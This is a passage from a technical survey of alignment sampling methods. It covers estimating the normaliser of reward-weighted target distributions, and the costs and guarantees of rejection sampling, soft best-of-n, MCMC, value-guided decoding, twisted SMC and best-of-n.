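Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more visible failure in *Differential Information*. They needed a different normaliser, the sum over all responses of π(y)/π_ref(y), for language models they had trained. They sampled responses from π and averaged 1/π_ref(y), but found the variance too high for the estimate to be usable. On one of their datasets, the log-probability of the reference model's own responses averaged −375 nats, so the numbers to be averaged were enormous and varied with the length and content of each response. They instead trained another model and used its entropy as a proxy for the quantity they wanted. Their weights contain inverse probabilities of whole texts, which alignment weights do not, so this is evidence about a harder sum than Z.

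### When rewards have a limit

An upper limit on the reward makes the problem much milder, because no unseen response can have an arbitrarily large weight. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the weights lie between 1 and e^(R/β), and a standard inequality gives

```
v ≤ (e^(R/β) − 1)² / (4 · e^(R/β))
```

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5,500, so 550,000 samples are enough for 10% error on any prompt with any reward in this range. The worst case is a task that the reference model solves about once in 22,000 attempts. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after the quantile transformation that Matrenok and colleagues use, v is only 4 and 400 samples are enough.

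An upper limit on the reward reduces the number of samples needed, even when the limit is high. If rewards follow the normal distribution with standard deviation 1 but no response can score above 4, the requirement at β = 0.1 falls from 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ samples to about 1.8 million.

Another upper limit on v is 1/p − 1, where p is the total probability the reference model gives to the top-scoring responses. This limit holds however small β becomes. In the three-response example p is 1%, so about 9,900 samples are enough for 10% error at any β. The limit is useful for a multiple-choice question or a short calculation. For an essay scored by a neural network, a single text may have the highest score, and its probability may be so small that the limit is too large to be useful.

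When the reward has a known maximum, we can also calculate which values of Z a sample has not ruled out. If all 50 samples fail, a success rate of up to 5.8% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. At β = 0.1, this allows any Z from 1 to about 1,280. This range describes the uncertainty better than an estimate of 1 with zero variance. Without a known maximum, no finite sample gives such an upper limit.

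The accuracy needed depends on how the estimate will be used. An error of 10% in Z changes β log Z by only about 0.1β, or 0.01 units of reward at β = 0.1. At the same β, an estimate of half the true value lowers β log Z by about 0.07. Someone comparing a policy's score with the maximum could accept that larger error and would need far fewer samples than 10% accuracy requires. Those samples would still have to include the rare responses that make up most of the sum.

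### The price of a sample

Each sample requires generating a response and scoring it. A neural network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a response of T tokens, a generator with P parameters and a reward model with P_r parameters, the cost is therefore about

```
2 · T · (P + P_r) operations per sample
```

With 500 tokens and 8 billion parameters in each model, this comes to 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need 0.16 seconds per sample. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, an estimate of Z with 10% error for a single prompt would then cost:

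| β | Samples | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 28 seconds |
| 0.5 | 5,360 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 14 minutes |
| 0.3 | 6.7 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 12 days |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 10³⁷ years |

Using the exp(KL) figure for the last row would reduce the time to about 26 trillion years. Z also differs for every prompt, so estimating it for a training set of 50,000 prompts at β = 0.5 would take one processor about 500 days before training began.

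The formula leaves out the prompt, which the generator can process once and reuse for all n responses. It also leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the formula underestimates the compute needed for very long responses.

The n responses can be generated in parallel to save time because they are independent, although the tokens within each response must be generated in order. When a processor generates a single response, it spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. It must read all of them for every token, which for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes. A batch of responses shares each pass through the parameters, so 64 responses may take little longer than one. The reward model is faster still, because it receives the finished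 response and can process all the tokens together. Parallel processing doesn't reduce the number of operations, so once the arithmetic units are fully used, doubling n doubles either the time or the number of processors.

Memory limits the size of a batch. While generating, a transformer keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token of every response. A typical model with 8 billion parameters needs about 130 kilobytes per token, or 65 megabytes for a 500-token response. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the generator and the reward model take up 32 gigabytes, leaving room for about 730 such responses at once. At 4,096 tokens per response, there is room for only about 90. A batch also takes as long as its longest response, unless new responses replace those that end early.

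Scoring a response can take more compute than generating it. A generative judge with 70 billion parameters that reads a 500-token response and writes a 500-token critique uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than 17 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model uses to generate the response. Programming tasks need test suites, whose running time doesn't depend on parameter counts. At ten seconds per suite, testing 5,360 programs takes about 15 hours of processor time. Rejecting unpromising responses before they are complete can save tokens, but the discarded responses still have to count towards the average when estimating Z.

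A smaller reward model looks like an obvious saving, but its errors pass through the exponential. Suppose its score equals the larger model's score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ. The average weight is then no longer Z:

```
E[exp((r + noise)/β)] = Z · exp(τ²/(2β²))
```

Taking more samples does not remove the extra factor, because upward errors raise the average weight by more than downward errors lower it. The noise also makes the weights more unequal, multiplying 1 + v by exp(τ²/β²).

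With β = 0.5 and a reward standard deviation of 1, noise of τ = 0.3 raises the number of samples needed for 10% random error from 5,360 to about 7,700. Shrinking the reward model from 8 billion parameters to 0.8 billion cuts the compute per sample by 45%, so total compute still falls by about 21%. But the expected value of the estimate is now 20% above Z, so the intended accuracy of 10% cannot be reached. At β = 0.1, the same noise inflates the estimate 90-fold and multiplies the required samples by about 8,100.

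Scoring each response several times does not help if the reward model is deterministic, since it repeats the same error. In principle, one can remove the small model's bias relative to the large model's Z by scoring all the responses with the small model, scoring a random subset with the large one, and adding the average difference between the two sets of weights on that subset to the small model's estimate. But the difference is greatest for rare, high-scoring responses, so at small β the subset has to be large enough to include them.

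## Sampling from the target without knowing its normaliser

Some uses of the target distribution require the value of Z, and others do not. Stating the probability of a response requires it, because the last step is a division by Z. Comparing two responses does not require Z, because it appears in both probabilities and cancels:

```
π∗(y₁|x) / π∗(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)
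```

In the three-response example at β = 0.5, C is therefore 0.546/0.900 ≈ 0.61 times as likely as A, regardless of how many other responses there are. Sampling from the target doesn't require Z either, because several algorithms use only such ratios or the rewards of sampled responses.

Sampling from the target can be hard even for a method that never computes Z, as the reward based on a logical formula shows. If the formula has 100 variables and at least one satisfying assignment, then at β = 0.014 the target gives satisfying assignments at least 89% of its probability. A few draws would almost certainly include one, so a sampler that was fast for every reward would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

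### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact draws from the target. It draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(x, y) − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the response, it draws another. An accepted response has probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the target. The average acceptance probability is Z/exp(R_max/β), so

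```
expected number of trials = exp(R_max/β) / Z
```

The procedure never uses the value of Z, but Z determines how long it takes. On the earlier task with a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, the expected number of trials is 22,026/221 ≈ 100. The sampler accepts every success and almost no failures, so it runs for about as long as it takes to draw one success.

Estimating Z to within 10% on the same task takes about 9,800 samples, roughly a hundred times as many as a single exact draw. On any task, the estimate takes at most 100 times as many samples as an exact draw, because if M is the expected number of trials per draw, the relative variance v of the weights is at most M − 1, and 10% accuracy requires 100v samples. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, β = 0.1 and no reward above 4, one exact draw takes about 46,000 trials and the estimate about 1.8 million samples.

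The method also needs a known upper limit on the reward, which a learned reward model may not have. Setting R_max too high by 0.2 at β = 0.1 multiplies the number of trials by 7.4. Setting it too low distorts the distribution, because a response above the supposed maximum would need an acceptance probability greater than one.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n has a fixed cost. It draws n responses from the reference model, computes their weights wᵢ = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β), and returns response i with probability

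```
wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_n)
```

The denominator is n times Ẑ, the Monte Carlo estimate of Z, so soft best-of-n uses an estimate of the normaliser without reporting it. It can't return a rare, high-reward response if none of the n responses is one.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a bound on the resulting error in terms of v:

```
KL(π∗ ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + v/n)
```

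For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier limit on v keeps the divergence below about 5,500/n at β = 0.1. On the task with a 1% success rate, the target returns a correct response 99.6% of the time. Soft best-of-n approaches this figure as n grows:

| n | Chance of a correct response | KL from the target (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.31 | 2.38 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
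| 500 | 99% | 0.003 | 0.18 |

A rejection sampler that stops after 100 trials also has about a 63% chance of returning a correct response. Otherwise it usually returns nothing, whereas soft best-of-n returns a wrong answer.

The bound is close when good responses are scarce in the sample and much too loose once they are common. The divergence can fall faster than the 1/n rate that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* presents as the best possible in general. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the divergence is 0.111 nats for n = 1, 0.030 for n = 2 and 0.007 for n = 4. Each doubling of n cuts it to about a quarter, which is a 1/n² rate.

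As β grows, the choice among the n candidates becomes uniform, and the output of soft best-of-n approaches an ordinary sample from the reference model. As β goes to 0 with n fixed, the method becomes best-of-n, which picks the best of the n candidates, while the target concentrates on the best of all possible responses. In the three-response example, the target's probability of C approaches 100%, but the probability that soft best-of-20 returns C approaches only 18%, the chance that C is among the 20 candidates.

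How far the method can move from the reference model also depends on n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1

```
KL(soft best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/β)) )
```

For n = 50 and β = 0.1, the limit on distance from the reference model is 3.9 nats. The target for the 1% task is 4.6 nats away, so fifty candidates can't reproduce it.

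### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The methods above discard all the information in a bad response. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead revises one response repeatedly, accepting or rejecting each revision so that the sequence of responses, called a chain, has the target as its long-run distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) applies this idea to alignment in a method called QAlign.

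From a current response y, QAlign chooses a position uniformly at random, keeps the tokens before it, and lets the reference model rewrite the rest. This gives a proposal y′, which replaces y with probability

```
min{ 1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β) · |y| / |y′| }
```

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. If QAlign rejects the proposal, y counts again as the next sample. The general rule for such chains, due to Metropolis and Hastings, compares the target probabilities of the two responses and the probabilities of proposing each from the other. Z cancels in the comparison of target probabilities. The reference model's probabilities cancel too, because it wrote both endings. The length ratio remains because a longer response has more positions to choose from. At β = 0.5, QAlign accepts a proposal of equal length that scores one unit lower 13.5% of the time, and it always accepts one that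 scores higher.

The method needs only rewards and the ability to continue a given text, so it could work with a model behind a paid interface that accepts a partial response. Since the average rewrite covers half the response, a chain of 1,024 samples generates about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent responses. However, the chain's steps must run in order, so with 500-token responses it generates about 256,000 tokens in sequence. Independent responses can run in parallel and all finish in the time it takes to generate 500 tokens.

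A chain can also find good responses more slowly than independent sampling. Suppose success depends entirely on the first token and the reference model picks the right one 1% of the time. Independent sampling succeeds after 100 attempts on average. A chain of 500-token responses rewrites the first token in one step out of 500, so it needs about 50,000 steps. The chain does better when a partly good response earns a higher reward, because it can keep the good opening and rework the ending. The theorem behind the method guarantees convergence to the target but gives no limit on the number of steps.

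Faria and Smith tested QAlign on the version of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model, from before preference training. Using the reward model released with it, they generated 1,024 responses per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following. They then took a majority vote over the final answers in the chain or, for open-ended instructions, chose the response most similar to the others. Weighted majority voting, which draws independent responses and weights their votes by exp(r/β), is the most informative baseline. It has the same target as QAlign, so the difference between the methods comes mainly from how they sample.

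| Benchmark | Plain majority | Weighted majority | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| MMLU-Redux | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| IFEval | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% |

QAlign leads weighted voting by almost 8 points on average, but much of this lead comes from IFEval, where weighting badly hurt performance. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is 3.3 points. QAlign's error rate was still falling at the largest budgets in a separate test on grade-school mathematics, which used Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model trained for the task.

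These results cover only moderate values of β. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half its proposals, which gave β = 0.5 for Tülu 3 and β = 1 for the mathematics test. With a much smaller β, the chain would reject most proposals that lower the reward and could stay near one response for a long time. They also measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how close the chain came to its target.

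### The soft value of a prefix

All of these methods wait for a complete response before using the reward. A method that could recognise a promising prefix, meaning the first part of a response, would waste less effort on bad ones. The right measure of promise for this target is the soft value:

```
V(s) = β · log W(s)
```

The soft value of a prefix s is V(s) = β log W(s), where W(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The soft value of a complete response is its reward, and that of the empty prefix is β log Z. With exact soft values, a sampler could draw each next token a in proportion to π_ref(a|x, s) · exp(V(s + a)/β), and normalising these weights takes only a sum over the vocabulary. The difficult part is computing or learning V, which contains a different sum over completions for each prefix.

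The soft value can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose one next token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of completions and 0 in the rest. At β = 0.1, the first token has a soft value of 0.5 and the second has 0.77. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the second is about 15 times as likely as the first under the target. Weighting by exp(average reward/β) would instead make the first about 55 times as likely as the second.

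*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) compares rejection sampling on whole responses with rejection sampling on single tokens. For whole responses, the number of trials grows with the largest ratio π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With exact soft values, a sampler can accept or reject each token separately, and the number of tokens it draws depends on the largest single-token ratio multiplied by the length. In the earlier example of 100 random bits, where the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.7, the largest ratio is 1.4 per bit and 1.4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ for the whole string. Rejection sampling would therefore draw about 4 × 10¹⁴ complete strings, or only about 140 single bits if it accepted or rejected each bit separately. An approximate sampler such as soft best-of-n would need far fewer strings than exact rejection, on the order of exp(KL) ≈ 3,700, but this number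 also grows exponentially with length.

### Errors in learned values

The usual way to learn soft values is to sample complete responses from the reference model and train a network to predict exp(r/β) from each prefix. This has the same weakness as estimating Z, since rare responses with very large weights may never appear in the training data. Small errors can also accumulate over a long response.

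Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, and a target that allows any string without c. A correct sampler chooses a and b equally often. If the learned value of exp(V/β) is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, the sampler chooses a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Over 400 tokens, this small bias produces a distance of about 0.37 from the target. Over 10,000 tokens, the distance is about 0.98, so the output is almost always distinguishable from a correct sample.

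Timing errors can be as harmful. If the network's values reflect the effect of each token one step late, the network gives every candidate for the next token the same value, and the sampler reproduces the reference model. Rohatgi and colleagues also find that errors do not accumulate with length when the learned values are the exact soft values of some other reward, a condition that ordinary regression does not guarantee.

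VGB lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. From a prefix s, it either adds a token a, with weight π_ref(a|x, s) · exp(V(s + a)/β), or removes the last token, with weight exp(V(s)/β). Half the time it stays where it is, to ensure convergence. If the learned values are within a constant factor of the truth everywhere and the final rewards are exact, the distribution of complete responses converges to the target, however long the responses are. In the late-value example, backtracking helps because the sampler can remove a bad token that the network detects only after the next one is added.

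The number of steps needed for the guarantee grows roughly as the cube of the response length, or as the square with a modification. For 500 tokens, the square is 250,000. In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete response, which takes less computation but can bias the output. On a task of writing Python test cases with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than token-level sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but showed no clear advantage in matching the distribution of data types. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits required more computation.

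With exponential weighting at β = 0.1, overestimating a token's soft value by 0.1 multiplies its weight by e ≈ 2.7. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) replaces the exponential with a threshold on the estimated value, so an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The paper proves that, under worst-case errors, the filtered policy changes less than the exponential one when the true values are far enough from the threshold. This advantage would disappear if many values were near the threshold. Filtering gains its robustness by no longer approximating the target.

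### Controlled decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a network called a prefix scorer to predict the average reward of a prefix's completions, not its soft value. One training method fits the scorer to the final rewards of sampled responses. Another, CD-Q, fits each prefix's score to the average score one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, and uses actual rewards only for complete responses. An average reward is easier to learn than an average of exponentials, but it can lead to very different choices, as the example of the certain and risky tokens shows.

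The scorer can guide generation in two ways. Tokenwise decoding multiplies each next-token probability by an exponential of the score. This optimises a separate trade-off between reward and KL divergence at each token, which Mudgal and colleagues describe as more restrictive than the objective for whole responses. Blockwise decoding draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response ends.

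The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was response length, blockwise decoding with K = 6 achieved about the same reward and KL divergence as best-of-50, with one eighth as many parallel candidates. The largest reported saving was tenfold. Blockwise decoding also lets a user see the first text after M tokens instead of waiting for complete responses.

The saving depends on how well the scorer predicts the final reward. Mudgal and colleagues' CD-Q scorer predicted length well, and length is a noise-free reward. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a scorer trained the same way identified the human-preferred response in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Blockwise decoding still improved on the reference model on that task and in summarisation, but it did not match best-of-n on either. Results improved with block size up to 32 tokens, the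 largest size tested, but larger blocks reduce the efficiency gain.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses learned values to direct computation but corrects for their errors at the end. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that generates K responses in parallel. A learned function ψ, called a twist, scores each prefix s and is ideally proportional to exp(V(s)/β). After adding a token a to a prefix s, the algorithm weights that response by ψ(s + a)/ψ(s). It then draws K prefixes with replacement in proportion to their weights, so promising prefixes are copied and poor ones are dropped. At the last token, it uses the true exp(r/β) in place of the twist.

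Multiplying the average weights across all steps gives an estimate of Z. The twists cancel from one step to the next, so the estimate is unbiased even when they are badly wrong, though bad twists make it very noisy. The algorithm can also use the twists to choose tokens, drawing each one in proportion to π_ref(a|x, s) · ψ(s + a). This requires a sum over the vocabulary at every step.

Zhao and colleagues also show how to bound log Z on both sides. The average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is a lower bound, for the same reason that the logarithm of a simple Monte Carlo estimate is biased low. For the upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target among the K responses and keep it every time the algorithm selects prefixes, which makes the average of log Ẑ too high.

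The effect is visible even without twists. On the task with a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, fifty ordinary samples give an average log Ẑ of 2.5, while log Z is 5.4. Replacing one of the fifty with an exact target sample raises the average to 6.4. The gap of almost four nats shows that fifty samples are too few, which neither the usual error bar nor the effective sample size shows. However, drawing the exact sample by rejection takes about 100 trials, and the lower and upper bounds hold only on average over runs.

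Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story generator, targeting stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. Simple sampling from the reference model generally found none, while selecting prefixes with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds close together. Using the twists to choose tokens brought the bounds together with orders of magnitude fewer parallel responses, and selecting prefixes as well made no further difference. These counts exclude the compute used to train the twists, and the test used a single prompt.

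Zhao and colleagues also used their bounds on log Z to measure how far trained models were from their targets. On a related task with a less extreme target, a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had a KL divergence of 0.98 nats from the target.

### Speculative rejection

Speculative rejection reduces the compute needed for best-of-n by dropping unpromising prefixes, and does not try to sample from the target. The algorithm in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts with far more responses than the processor could store at full length. When memory is nearly full, it scores the partial responses with the ordinary reward model and stops the lowest-scoring fixed fraction, such as half. The rest continue until memory fills again, and the algorithm finally returns the highest-scoring complete response.

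This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner, but nobody knows that cutoff in advance. Reward models also usually train on complete responses, so an answer that starts slowly may score badly and be stopped early.

Best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection achieved on one, with similar waiting time, in tests on general instructions using Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, whose shorter responses leave fewer opportunities to reject. Some of speculative rejection's advantage may come from software, since Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library function and their own method with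 an optimised system.

GPT-4-Turbo also compared responses from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. Speculative rejection won 66% of its comparisons on average over three models, and best-of-3,840 won 63%. For Mistral 7B the order was reversed, with best-of-3,840 winning 76% and speculative rejection 69%.

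## Best-of-n sampling and how its reward grows with n

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one the reward model scores highest. We assume for now that the reward model is correct, so this sample really is the best of the n. Simple formulas that don't require an estimate of Z then describe what the method returns, how far it moves from the reference model and how much reward it gains.

### The best-of-n distribution

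Let F(y) be the reward quantile of a response y, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores no higher than y. Assume that rewards are continuous, so ties never occur. Best-of-n returns y if one of the draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower, which they do with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so

```
π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · n · F(y)^(n−1)
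```

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that the best-of-n distribution has the same form as the target distribution, which is the reference model multiplied by an increasing function of the reward. Since F is at most 1, no response becomes more than n times as likely as before. With n = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and the median response 0.0005 times as likely. Only responses above about the 83rd percentile become more likely.

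Real responses are discrete, and the model can draw the same one twice. For responses with distinct rewards, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability

```
π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n
```

where F⁻(y) is the probability of scoring strictly lower than y. The first term is the chance that no draw beats y, and the second removes the cases in which every draw falls short of it. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, best-of-4 returns A 65.6% of the time, B 30.5% and C 3.9%. C had a probability of 1% under the reference model, so its factor is 3.9, just under the maximum of 4.

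### A target distribution whose normaliser is 1/n

The continuous formula is itself a target distribution. Take log F as the reward and set β = 1/(n − 1). Then exp(r/β) = F^(n−1), and because F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference model,

```
Z = ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 1/n
```

Matrenok and colleagues give the normaliser for a log-quantile reward as Z = β/(β + 1), which equals 1/n when β = 1/(n − 1). Dividing by Z therefore gives the factor n in the best-of-n formula. For example, best-of-16 samples exactly from the target with β = 1/15 and Z = 1/16.

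The normaliser is known in advance because best-of-n weights responses by rank, and ranks have the same distribution for every prompt and every continuous reward. Best-of-n always uses n draws, which is also the average number rejection sampling would need to produce one exact draw from the same target distribution.

A drawback of best-of-n is that the user cannot choose how the size of a reward affects which response is returned. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses. Best-of-4 returns the better one 94% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 2. With β = 0.5, a sample from the target distribution based on the original rewards is the better response 50.5% of the time when the difference is 0.01 and 98.2% of the time when it is 2.

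The same insensitivity applies across prompts. With continuous rewards, best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the reference model on every prompt. At β = 0.5, the ordinary target moves 2 nats when rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.02 nats when the standard deviation is 0.1. When a prompt's answers are all about equally good, best-of-n therefore moves just as far from the reference model but gains little reward.

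The two distributions can coincide. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n equals the ordinary target if and only if the reward is log F up to a shift and a positive scale. Such a reward has a maximum b, and the probability of a reward below some level l falls off exponentially as l decreases:

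```
P(r ≤ l) = exp((l − b) / (β(n − 1)))     for l ≤ b
```

The β that satisfies this condition depends on n, so a reward that meets it at n = 16 needs a different β at n = 64.

### Distance from the reference model and win rate

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is the average of log(n · F^(n−1)) over the responses it returns. Their quantiles are the highest of n uniform random numbers, whose logarithm averages −1/n, so

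```
KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n
```

Researchers long treated this formula as the exact divergence for language models. Beirami and colleagues show that for discrete responses it is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n.

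| n | KL formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | n/(n + 1) | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98.5% | 75.0% |

The formula grows without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the divergence from the reference model of a policy that always gives the better output. Once the sample almost certainly includes the best response, further draws change almost nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence likewise never exceeds log(1/p), where p is the reference model's success rate.

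The formula is usually accurate for long responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million and n is 64, the error is at most 0.008 nats. But on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula overstated the divergence for Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, even at n of about 20.

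They also propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability of the returned response. In the two-output example at n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. Because the formula can overstate the divergence, published graphs of reward against KL that rely on it may overstate how far best-of-n moved from the reference model to reach a given reward.

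If no responses tie, best-of-n beats the reference model with probability n/(n + 1), because best-of-n draws n responses, the reference model draws one, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. Ties lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound in general. With only two equally likely outputs, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, because the reference model also produces the better output half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

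### How much reward n samples buy

Unlike win rate, which depends only on how rewards rank, the gain in reward depends on their distribution. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is the standard deviation multiplied by the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. For comparison, the target distribution has the highest average reward possible at the same KL divergence. With normal rewards, that average is √(2 · KL) standard deviations above the reference model's.

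| n | KL bound (nats) | Mean reward, best-of-n | Mean reward, target at equal KL | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Best-of-n obtains 91% to 94% of the highest possible gain in reward. It also has the higher win rate in every row, because its rewards vary less. At n = 1,000, their standard deviation is about 0.35, compared with 1 for the target. About 16% of the target's responses score above 4.44, compared with about 0.5% of best-of-1,000's. These responses raise the target's average reward, but a win counts the same toward the win rate whatever its margin.

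The table also shows that returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes 62.5 times as much compute and does not quite double the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the average highest of n normal draws is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. It does so slowly: at n = 1,000 the bound is 3.72, while the actual average is 3.24.

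Faria and Smith use a more accurate formula for the typical highest reward, in standard deviations above the mean:

```
√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))
```

This gives 3.12 at n = 1,000. The distribution around that point is skewed upwards, which raises the predicted average to 3.27. They found that the approximation closely fits simulated maximum rewards for n of 32 or more.

At the earlier estimate of 0.16 seconds of processor time per sample, 16 samples take 2.6 seconds and 1,000 take 160 seconds. Raising the average reward by one more standard deviation, from 3.24 to 4.24, takes about 50,000 samples and more than two hours.

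Diminishing returns do not depend on the normal distribution. For any rewards with a finite average, the expected gain from one more sample is

```
E[highest of n + 1] − E[highest of n] = ∫ F(r)^n · (1 − F(r)) dr
```

where F(r) is the probability of a reward no higher than r. Raising F to a higher power can only shrink the integral, so each sample adds no more than the one before. For normal rewards the eleventh sample adds 0.048 standard deviations and the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.004. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between this shrinking gain and the cost of generation.

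The shape of the reward distribution's right tail determines how fast the gain from each extra sample shrinks. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average highest reward among n samples is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly as log n and reaches 7.49 at n = 1,000. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the average highest reward is n/(n + 1), which reaches 0.94 at n = 16 and can't exceed 1.

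*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) forecasts the reward at large n by estimating the mean and standard deviation from a smaller sample and assuming a normal right tail. With a total budget of 1,000 samples, its schedule uses 65 for estimation. The forecast depends on the assumed tail because 65 responses provide little information about the actual one. If no response could score more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, best-of-n could not reach the forecast for n = 1,000, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

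Best-of-n needs more samples to achieve a given improvement in quality per token when responses are longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a reward that averages independent scores for m symbols. High and low scores tend to cancel over a long sequence, so the number of samples needed to raise the average by ε grows exponentially with m · ε². For example, a string of 100 random bits contains 50 ones on average. Picking the best of roughly 20,000 strings, which total two million bits, raises that average to 70. Drawing each bit twice and keeping the better value raises it to 75 with 200 bits. This method needs a separate score for each bit, which a reward model that scores complete responses does not provide.

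### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Whether best-of-n is nearly optimal depends on what it is supposed to optimise. Gui and colleagues ask which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses, so the answer is the target distribution for a reward equal to F:

```
π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(c · F(y)) · c / (e^c − 1)
```

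The constant c corresponds to 1/β and sets the divergence. At the same divergence as best-of-2, this policy wins 67.6% of comparisons, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. The difference is largest at n = 2 and falls to 0.4 percentage points at n = 4 and about 0.01 points at n = 16.

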